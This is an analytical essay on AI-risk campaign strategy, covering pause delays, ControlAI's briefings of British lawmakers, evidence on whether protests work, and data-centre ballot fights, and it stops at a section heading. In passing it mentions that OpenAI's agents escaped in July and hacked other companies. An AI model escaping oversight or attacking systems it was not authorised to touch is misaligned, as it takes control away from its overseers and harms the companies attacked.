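Even if the early demands did help, they have not yet won much. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay would be this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It also estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's estimate and the paper's both come from the AI Futures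 Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September to make AI safer.

Some campaigners regard Anthropic's offer to slow down as almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the details he changed that to 85.

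But campaigners could accept the waiting period and ask for a longer one. Gould and Bostock's 60-day estimate implies about two days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a wait of nearly six months would delay superintelligence by a year, though the wait needed is probably longer because longer waits seem to add less delay per day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A campaign that asked for a one-year wait would be asking for something close to a pause on AI that improves itself, and Amodei would have to explain why a year is unreasonable if 90 days is reasonable.

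## Should campaigns address the public or go straight to lawmakers?

If most voters already want AI restricted, a campaign could stop advertising to them and show lawmakers the polls. Only a few hundred people vote on a bill, and a small team can meet many of them in a year. Sceptics reply that lawmakers ignore worries about AI because nobody loses a seat over them, so a campaign has to make voters care more before lawmakers will do much.

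The two sides disagree about what holds lawmakers back. If lawmakers don't know what their voters want, a poll might change their votes. If they know but see no danger in ignoring it, only pressure from constituents will.

### Do politicians know what voters think?

Politicians are often wrong about what their own voters think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues and compared the answers with polling. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, and Republicans were further off. This may be partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators.

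Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found similar mistakes among senior staff in Congress. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later found that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also overestimated how right-wing voters were.

None of these studies covered AI, which doesn't divide neatly into left and right, so lawmakers could misjudge public opinion on it in either direction. They do seem to be right that few voters treat AI as a top issue, judging by Punchbowl News' survey of congressional staff. A campaign can truthfully tell lawmakers that most voters want slower AI development, but not that most will choose a candidate on that basis.

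Polls can change how legislators vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters across New Mexico about a spending proposal that the state legislature was about to consider. They sent a random selection of legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators voted in line with their constituents much more often than legislators who received nothing.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter got a much worse result in a study published in 2021. They invited 2,346 American legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought. The New Mexico legislators received one number about a vote they were about to cast, while the dashboard covered many subjects and wasn't tied to a particular vote. An AI campaign should probably save its district polls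 for the week of a vote.

Messages from constituents can work too, even on an issue that gets little public attention. In a Michigan experiment, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) found that phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Again, the callers asked for a vote on a particular bill.

### How ControlAI approached Parliament

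ControlAI has tested going straight to lawmakers more thoroughly than any other AI campaign. It began briefing British parliamentarians in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings she gave for the group up to February 2026. All but 14 were with parliamentarians themselves. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

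The group asked each of them to sign its British statement, which calls for the binding regulation the government had promised, not a ban. The statement also notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says specialised AI is useful but superintelligence would threaten national security.

Staffers and MPs who saw the draft warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February. This shows that the advice was wrong, and that a message that tests badly with the public can still succeed in a half-hour meeting. ControlAI didn't try a version without the word, however, so the result doesn't show that extinction is the best message for lawmakers.

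The first ten signatures were the hardest. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another, and then supporters began introducing their colleagues. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties, as one would expect when neither has told its members what to think about the issue. One lawmaker interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She advises giving lawmakers something to do and keeping the message the same for every listener.

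lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the statement had 125 signers by 5 May 2026, including 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. In late July, Ahmed put the total at "more than 125". lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI supplied much of lgonza's data.

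Among politicians who met with the campaign and did not already support it, about 48.5% signed afterward. That rate would probably be lower among the rest of Parliament, because people who agree to meet a campaign group are more open to it than people who ignore its emails. If roughly 160 meetings each had a 48.5% chance of producing a signature, they produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, which suggests that many signers never needed a briefing.

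Emails from the public produced far fewer signatures than briefings did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. A briefing produced a signature about half the time. The emails may have helped in other ways, by getting ControlAI a meeting or showing an MP that a constituent cared. But 10,000 emails across 650 constituencies is only about 15 per MP, too few to make an MP worry about losing their seat.

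### Was it cheap?

About three people did the British parliamentary work over 16 months, a total of four years of staff time, and gained about 31 signatures per person per year. If each adviser cost £80,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, each signature cost about £2,600. Counting all 15 of ControlAI's staff at its largest would raise that to £12,800, but many of them worked on other things. On either estimate, the total cost was well below the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against one candidate in New York.

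lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. That depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The table counts only MPs, and takes half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signers as its number.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
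| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, which had only one or two people working on Parliament but could call on 75,000 registered supporters. But ControlAI had the harder subject, since many of the people it met had never heard of superintelligence, while Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began.

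The two fastest campaigns both had public support that MPs could see. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Before the People's Pledge started, a poll had found 61% support for a referendum, and 81 Conservative MPs later defied their party to vote for one. But lgonza picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so the comparison leaves out those that mobilised the public and achieved nothing. Even Greenpeace, which collected more than 220,000 pledges from voters before the 2024 election, turned them into only about 10,000 emails to candidates.

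### What did the signatures change?

ControlAI's supporters have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda but have not changed the law. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In the first, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

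In March, the MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped write it, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

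Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence followed on 8 September. Out-Law News reports that it would restrict both superintelligence and work leading towards it, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law, but MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose them to raise awareness.

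The letter is still the campaign's most impressive result. The original statement asked the government to keep a promise it had already made, so a Labour MP could sign it without contradicting the party. The letter called for a ban that the government opposed, yet it attracted at least three-quarters as many MPs and peers as the statement had in May. Some supporters have also gone further on their own, such as the former defence secretary Des Browne, who signed the statement and has since argued for a ban in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI (Browne, 2026). But OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, so the briefings can't account for all of this support.

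ControlAI's Canadian statement, which calls for an international ban, is another test of a harder demand. One person has done nearly all the briefing. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that more than 135 lawmakers have been briefed since July 2025 and that more than 40 publicly support the statement. That is about 30%, compared with nearly half in Britain, although the Canadian statement has been public only since June.

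Most of the people ControlAI has persuaded in Britain don't decide policy. British governments control most of Parliament's timetable and usually its votes, and ministers hear mainly from industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, but it can't match industry's access. Its advantage is public support, which it makes little use of in quiet meetings with backbenchers.

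### Briefing Congress

In the United States, campaigners mostly meet congressional staff rather than members. By May, ControlAI's American team, little more than one full-time person, had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. Staffers have little time for any single proposal. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal.

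Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. García Martínez quotes him as being surprised by how little many congressional offices knew. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that did not know existing whistleblower laws left out AI developers. A few months later, a representative's district director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

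Akash Wasil, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in mid-2023, gave a similar account on LessWrong. He described the staff as open-minded and mostly without firm views. Both men found ignorance more often than hostility, which is encouraging for anyone planning to brief Congress. But being polite to visitors is part of a staffer's job, so staff may have seemed more receptive than they were, and neither account mentions a bill that passed because of the meetings.

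Companies can also afford to keep lobbying. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. The Center for AI Policy could not find enough donors, and Green-Lowe warned that it would have to close within 30 days and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. A group that depends on relationships with lawmakers loses much of what it spent building them if its funding stops.

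### Have officials already made up their minds?

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a post written when Elon Musk still had a role in the US government, argues that further attempts to persuade officials and experts have almost no value. According to the post, persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. Researchers and Washington officials had already heard the case for AI risk and chosen a side, while most of the general public still thought of AI as a chatbot. The post therefore recommends that campaigners inform the public, whose pressure would give politicians a reason to act.

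The post was probably right about the handful of people who were running American AI policy at the time, but it was wrong about officials in general. Half of the British politicians ControlAI met changed their public position after one meeting. Green-Lowe's offices had never heard the arguments, so they can't have rejected them. Experts can also change their minds, as the policy professionals in Coppock's flat-tax experiment did.

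Other campaigners reply that political will is now the main shortage. They argue that researchers already know of many safety measures that companies don't adopt for fear of falling behind. A law binding every company could remove that fear, but more research won't. Yet García Martínez cites Green-Lowe's estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Both lobby for a living, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the events of 2026 well. Congress has not passed a pause even though the heads of the largest AI companies have asked for a slower pace.

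But officials may lack "political will" either because they don't believe AI is dangerous or because they believe it but don't want to face the political consequences of restricting it. Briefings can help with disbelief. The British government has heard ControlAI's case and still opposes the bill, so it presumably has other reasons. Another hundred meetings with backbenchers may not overcome those reasons, but voters could if enough of them cared.

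Convincing officials that AI will be extremely powerful can also make them want more of it. ControlAI's Luciana Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities" as well as recognition of superintelligence as a threat. A government could easily make the investment and ignore the threat. This is a good reason to bring a specific bill to a briefing, which ControlAI now does.

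### How can a campaign tell whether it is making progress?

ControlAI treats its work as a funnel. It contacts lawmakers, briefs those who agree to meet, asks them to sign, encourages them to speak publicly, and helps them propose amendments or bills. Counting how many lawmakers reach each stage shows where the campaign is losing them. In Britain, the campaign stalls between proposing a law and passing one.

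Early results such as meetings and signatures are easy to count but can be misread. A meeting takes the same effort whether or not it changes anything, and a campaign that reports meetings to its donors will be tempted to hold more of them with people who already agree. A backbencher's signature counts as much as a minister's would, and a signature from someone who would have spoken out anyway counts as a success. Percentages can mislead too. lgonza says ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but 125 signers are 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords alone. It seems that the 125 includes 32 signers from the devolved legislatures, while the 1,400 leaves out their colleagues.

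An election can also remove a campaign's supporters from office. The Conservative Environment Network, another of lgonza's comparisons, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost heavily in 2024. ControlAI is better protected because its supporters come from several parties.

Better measures count actions that require some sacrifice from a lawmaker, such as voting against the party, using a rare chance to propose a bill on AI, or raising AI when no campaigner has asked. For the public, the equivalent is whether people name AI as an important problem without prompting. Donors could agree on these measures in advance so that a campaign can't choose the flattering ones afterwards.

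A campaign could also run an experiment, since it can't brief everyone at once. It could list 600 MPs who have never had a briefing, invite a random half this year and the rest next year, and compare what the two halves do in the meantime. If 10% of the invited MPs signed, including those who declined a meeting, and 2% of the others signed anyway, about 135 MPs in each half would be enough to detect the difference. The comparison should count speeches and votes too, though a difference in those might be harder to detect. MPs talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the half still waiting, and the experiment would understate what the briefings achieved, especially if ControlAI is right that supporters recruit their colleagues. For donors, that is a safer mistake than overstating the effect, which they risk by counting signatures.

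## Do protests change opinion and policy?

PauseAI has less money than the AI industry and less access to ministers, but it can hold marches. The effect of a march is hard to measure because protests are usually biggest where people already agree with them. If a county holds a large rally against taxes and later votes for the anti-tax party, the rally may have won votes, or the county's voters may already have opposed taxes. Researchers can't randomly assign protests to towns, but rain on the day of a protest lowers turnout in some towns and not others, roughly at random.

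### The rainfall method

Some people who would have joined a protest stay at home if it rains. Once researchers allow for how often a place gets rain at that time of year, whether it rains on one particular day is mostly luck. Places that got wet on the day of a protest should therefore resemble places that stayed dry, except that fewer people marched. This is a natural experiment, a study that uses a chance event in place of random assignment. To estimate the effect of each protester, researchers divide one difference by another:

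votes gained per protester = (votes in dry places − votes in rainy places) ÷ (protesters in dry places − protesters in rainy places)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people march in a typical dry town and 400 in a typical rainy town of the same size. If the protesters' party later gets 300 more votes in the dry town than in the rainy one, the 100 extra protesters added three votes each.

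That answer is right only if rain affects votes solely through the number of marchers. But rain can also cut the speeches short or keep television crews away. The calculation then attributes those effects to the 100 missing marchers, so three votes is too high. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* draws on 289 studies to list 194 possible problems of this kind.

In the 2017 blog post *When do protests affect policy?*, a statistician objects that the places being compared are not really identical and that their rainfall is correlated. If neighbouring counties get rain together, 3,000 counties provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent observations would.

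Researchers can check for some of these problems with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis using rain on days when nobody protested. If rain on those days also seems to change the next election, the method is measuring something other than the effect of the protest.

### Four American protests

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, estimate that rally attendance by an extra 0.1% of a county's population raised the county's Republican vote share by 1.9 percentage points in the 2010 midterms. That is about 12.6 Republican votes per extra protester. None of the placebo dates they tried between 1980 and 2008 produced as large an effect.

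Since each protester has only one vote, most of the 12 votes gained per protester must have come from other people. Madestam and colleagues think local organisation explains this, because people who met at the rallies formed groups, raised money and talked to their neighbours for the next year and a half. Rain on the day of the rallies lowered the Republican vote without raising the Democratic one, which suggests that much of the effect came from activating people who were already sympathetic. But people in dry places also became more supportive of the Tea Party's views. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies voted more conservatively afterwards, which is some of the best evidence that a protest can affect policy.

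Hungerman and Moorthy (2020), in *Every Day is Earth Day*, studied effects over a much longer period. Between 20 and 25 million Americans took part in marches, litter clean-ups and school lessons on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. Ten to 20 years later, people in places with bad weather that day were less supportive of spending on the environment, especially if they had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more birth defects. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference.

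The result for attitudes is believable, since the day was aimed at students, but the result for birth defects is harder to accept. In one of Hungerman and Moorthy's surveys, a typical increase in rain lowered participation by only about one percentage point, so it's hard to see how rain could have affected births a decade later unless it also spoiled the day for those who came.

About three million people joined the Women's March in January 2017. *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election* (Larreboure and González, 2021) estimates that 1,000 extra protesters in a county gained women and minority candidates about 3,000 votes in 2018, regardless of party. The estimate relies on differences in attendance predicted by the weather. Rain did not predict attendance, so Larreboure and González used an algorithm to search 50 weather measures for one that did, and it selected unusual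 temperatures. Searching that many measures makes a fluke more likely, although the same measure from earlier years did not predict attendance.

The evidence on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 is weaker than its publicity suggests. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* (2025) reports that counties with protests shifted 1.2 to 1.8 points towards the Democrats, after an early backlash that faded. *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the protests did not raise turnout, so they seem to have changed minds. But the study did badly on its placebo tests. Rain appeared to affect the election in six of nine periods outside the main protests, including a fortnight that began almost a month before George Floyd's death. The researchers reply that a wet April often precedes a wet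 June, so April's rain could partly stand in for June's. That may be true, but the same results could appear if rainy counties were changing for some unrelated reason.

### Pooling the results

Michael Dickens, a blogger who has donated to PauseAI's American branch and says he would prefer to find that protests work, combined the best of these studies. He left out the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo tests. Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies reported the effect per protester in a form he could pool. Averaged across those two, the protesters' side gained about 12 points of vote share if 1% of a place's population protested.

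An average of two studies is fragile, especially if researchers who found no effect never published. Dickens tested how much this could matter by adding, for each real study, a hypothetical one that found no effect. The estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. He still thinks there is a 90% chance that protests work in some circumstances.

Dickens also checked a 2022 review by Social Change Lab, the group behind the British trial of AI messages. He agreed with its main conclusions, including that protests can shift votes by 2% to 5%, but thought the group relied too much on weak studies. For example, the group treated the Black Lives Matter result as proof of cause and effect. It also said that comparing similar counties with and without civil rights protests could mimic an experiment, although protests may have happened where opinion was already moving.

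Another critic, in *Protest movements how effective are they*, was harsher about the lab's own surveys of the British public before and after protests. People may tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and hearing about a protest may make them more likely to do so. The critic also warned against counting significant results, because if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something with no effect, about 50 would find one by chance.

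### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be the ones that worked. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) avoided this bias by identifying 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to a possible war with Iran. They looked for changes across the country when each wave began, and compared counties that had protests with counties that didn't.

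The protests drew attention only briefly. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that tweets and Google searches about the protesters' issue jumped when a wave of protests began and returned to normal in about ten days. More people told Gallup that the issue was one of the country's most important problems, but this increase faded within about four months. Much of the increase may have been a reaction to whatever had set off the protests, since marches planned months ahead had little or no effect on the Gallup answers.

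Gethin and Pons compared counties and found that protests barely moved opinions on policy. They could rule out an average change of more than one percentage point. The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave, when liberal views on race rose by about four points nationwide. The extraordinary media coverage may explain this rise, or people may have been reacting to the video of George Floyd's death more than to the protests. Size can't explain it, because both the first Women's March and the 2018 March for Our Lives against gun violence drew more people in their data.

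### How could both be right?

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier version of their paper, Gethin and Pons compared counties and could rule out a change of more than three points in support for Donald Trump. The rainfall studies mostly find differences of one or two points between wet and dry places, which would be too small to show up in that comparison but large enough to decide a close election.

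The studies also mostly measured different things. Gethin and Pons mainly looked at whether public opinion changed in the weeks and months after a protest. The Tea Party study looked at votes 19 months later, after local groups had been at work, and the Earth Day study looked at outcomes at least seven years later. A march could leave public opinion unchanged but introduce 50 people who go on to run a campaign together. Most marches probably don't produce such a group, which would explain why the average protest wave achieved so little.

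Both could also be wrong. Using rainfall to estimate the effect of protests may overstate it, for the reasons Mellon lists, while comparisons between counties miss the effect on people in counties without a protest who saw one on television.

The evidence on policy is thinner. In the revised version of their paper, Gethin and Pons found that the Black Lives Matter protests increased legislative activity on racial issues. *Defended or defunded?*, which covers the 300 largest American cities, found that the protests did not affect city police budgets but did lead states to adopt police reforms. Protesters had demanded that cities "defund the police", so the state reforms were milder than what they had sought.

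Civil rights protesters achieved much more. According to Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Congress passed landmark civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965. Wasow found that nonviolent protests tended to come just before front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights. Organisers held marches in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. AI campaigners need that kind of public attention, but civil rights protesters got it through years of mass protest, and they were often beaten in front of the cameras.

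### Do disruptive groups help moderate ones?

An unpopular protest group can still help more moderate groups, which is called a positive radical flank effect. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose slightly, and the rise was linked to increased awareness of Just Stop Oil.

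There was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the disruption, so other news that week could have caused some of the rise. But experiments suggest a similar effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) had people read about fictional climate and animal rights groups. A moderate group gained support when another group used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, but not when the other group only had a radical agenda.

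If that holds for AI, PauseAI is a poor radical flank, because its marches are orderly even though its demand is radical. Stop AI, a smaller American group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, fits that role better. The moderate group also has to be well known to benefit. Most British people have heard of Friends of the Earth, but few could name a moderate AI safety group. In lab studies, disruptive tactics usually make people like the disruptive group less, so a movement whose only well-known group is disruptive would lose support for that group without gaining any for a moderate one.

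### Violence

The evidence that violence backfires is stronger than most of the evidence that peaceful protest works. After Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out. Wasow used rainfall that week to estimate that they moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans. Rain later in April, when few protests took place, had no such effect. In his simulations of the 1968 presidential election without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time. Wasow also estimated that counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 points towards the Democrats, though that estimate doesn't use rainfall.

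A riot in Barcelona in 2016 provided another natural experiment because it broke out during a survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) found that support for the 15-M anti-austerity movement was 12 points lower among people interviewed afterwards. The drop came from people outside the movement's core supporters. Gethin and Pons likewise found that protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent.

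Violent protest occasionally increases support for a policy. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased support for some education measures on the ballot. But the riot followed the acquittal of police officers whom millions had seen beating Rodney King on video, and AI campaigners have no comparable grievance that would lead the public to excuse violence.

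The AI dispute has already produced violence. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man once associated with Stop AI, which also insists on nonviolence. Such attacks would be wrong even if they worked, and campaigners have good reason to think they don't. Wasow found that violence by protesters was followed by headlines about riots instead of civil rights, and a firebombing similarly leads to coverage of security instead of AI.

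Studies of riots may not predict how one attacker affects a movement, since the public can tell an individual from a crowd. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, so the attack did no obvious lasting damage to the cause. But a small movement is easier to define by its worst follower than a movement with millions of peaceful members, and lawmakers who meet campaigners in private could quickly become unwilling to be seen with them.

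### How big are the AI protests?

AI protests are growing but still tiny. PauseAI's February 2026 march in London drew about 300 people. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September after a researcher at Anthropic put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%.

PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of marchers, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000. Hundreds more marched with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance and data centres but does not mention extinction.

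Even if the figure of 1,000 is right, turnout has only roughly tripled in a year when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and the heads of the industry asked for a slowdown. Public worry is evidently not enough to produce large protests. *PauseAI*, a Walsroder Zeitung article on why concern about AI brings out so few people, profiles a German activist who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to work on the issue. The movement has only a few members who are extremely committed.

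Hunger strikes suit a movement like that because they require commitment more than large numbers of people. In September 2025, one man began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others did so outside Google DeepMind's in London. The longest strike lasted about a month. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands. A hunger strike shows that the striker is sincere, which might matter to employees who see it every day. The companies' change of position came a year later, after much more dramatic events, so there is little reason to credit the strikes.

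### From millions of protesters to hundreds

Every protest in the rainfall studies was far larger than anything AI campaigners have organised.

| Protest | People | Approximate share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Day, 1970 | 20–25 million | 10% |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | 15–26 million | 5–8% |
| Women's March, 2017 | 3 million | 0.9% |
| Tea Party, 2009 | 440,000–810,000 | 0.14–0.26% |
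| PauseAI in London, November 2026 | At most about 1,000 | 0.0014% |

If these results scaled down proportionally, February's 300 marchers would have produced about 3,800 votes at the Tea Party's rate of 12.6 votes per protester, or 900 at the Women's March's rate of three. Winning that many votes through television advertising, at the earlier estimate of $200 per vote, would cost about $750,000 or $180,000.

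Neither figure is believable. Tea Party supporters could vote for the Republican in almost any district, while people who saw PauseAI's march and wanted a pause had no major party to vote for. Counties with a Tea Party rally averaged about 815 attendees, so PauseAI's November march was a respectable size compared with a single county's rally. But the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on the same day, and news of each one made the others look like part of a national movement.

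The Tea Party's local organising is probably the easiest part for a small movement to copy. If most of a rally's value comes from the people who meet there and keep working, PauseAI should care less about how many people see a march than about how many marchers come to the next meeting. Public opinion matters less, since most people already lean towards PauseAI's position and the 14 waves suggest that marching would change few other minds.

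The choice of London may also be a mistake. Dolan reports that the Black Lives Matter protests had their strongest effects in smaller counties, perhaps because people are more likely to notice a protest in a small town than in a big city. That finding comes from the study with the failed placebo tests, so it is only weak evidence. But 30 people protesting outside a town hall could plausibly get the attention of the local paper and the local MP, while adding 30 people to a protest in central London would hardly change the size of the crowd.

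## Should AI-risk campaigns join forces with people who oppose AI for other reasons?

Members of the largest popular movement against AI in the United States want to stop companies from building data centres near their homes. Data centres are huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. People who fear losing control of AI could gain thousands of active allies by joining this movement, but it is mostly not about what AI might do, so the two groups may want different things.

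### How big is the fight over data centres?

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, had counted 843 groups opposing data centres by mid-2026, with groups in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The count had more than doubled from the end of 2025 to reach 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but it barely grew in the second.

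Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The total for the next three months was 45 projects worth $68 billion. These totals count a project delayed by a few months the same as one that was blocked. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports a stricter count by another tracker, Relae. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects outright, worth an estimated $64 billion, in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier.

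The movement has not stopped the industry from growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets vacant.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March, 71% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of adults strongly opposed one. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. At about the same time, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed to a local data centre, most likely because it let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, while Gallup's four answers were all for or against. By July, Annenberg's figure had risen to 61%, with just 14% in favour (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

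### What did the ballot measures ask?

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes that number from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and from results that CNBC gathered. Ballotpedia's own *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 47 measures for the year, of which 46 went against data centres. The totals agree because six of the 47 votes took place before November, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026).

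The measures varied a lot, and some were not binding. The examples below come from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

| What voters chose | Where |
|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | Granville, Piqua and three other places in Ohio |
| Ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | Sunbury and three other places in Ohio |
| Require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million | One community in Wisconsin |
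| Refuse to allow data centres in a particular area | Eldorado Valley, Nevada |
| Advise local government against data centres | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey |
| Reject extra reviews of large industrial projects | Harwood, North Dakota |

Harwood was the exception, but its voters hardly endorsed data centres. The measure they rejected would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large future projects, and would not have affected the data centre the town had already approved. It lost 325 to 105 (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it.

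Residents are most likely to force a vote where a project has already made them angry, so the figure of 40 of 41 overstates how likely voters across the country would be to do the same. These voters also had less to lose than those in Sonoma County who rejected the ban on large animal farms, because the proposed data centres didn't employ anyone yet.

Still, voters seem to care more about data centres than about AI in general. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres together had strongly influenced which congressional candidate they chose. The question named both subjects, and many voters would probably say the same about several other issues if asked. But almost nobody had named AI when Gallup asked what the country's most important problem was, so data centres may give campaigners some of the salience that AI risk lacks.

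### What would an alliance offer?

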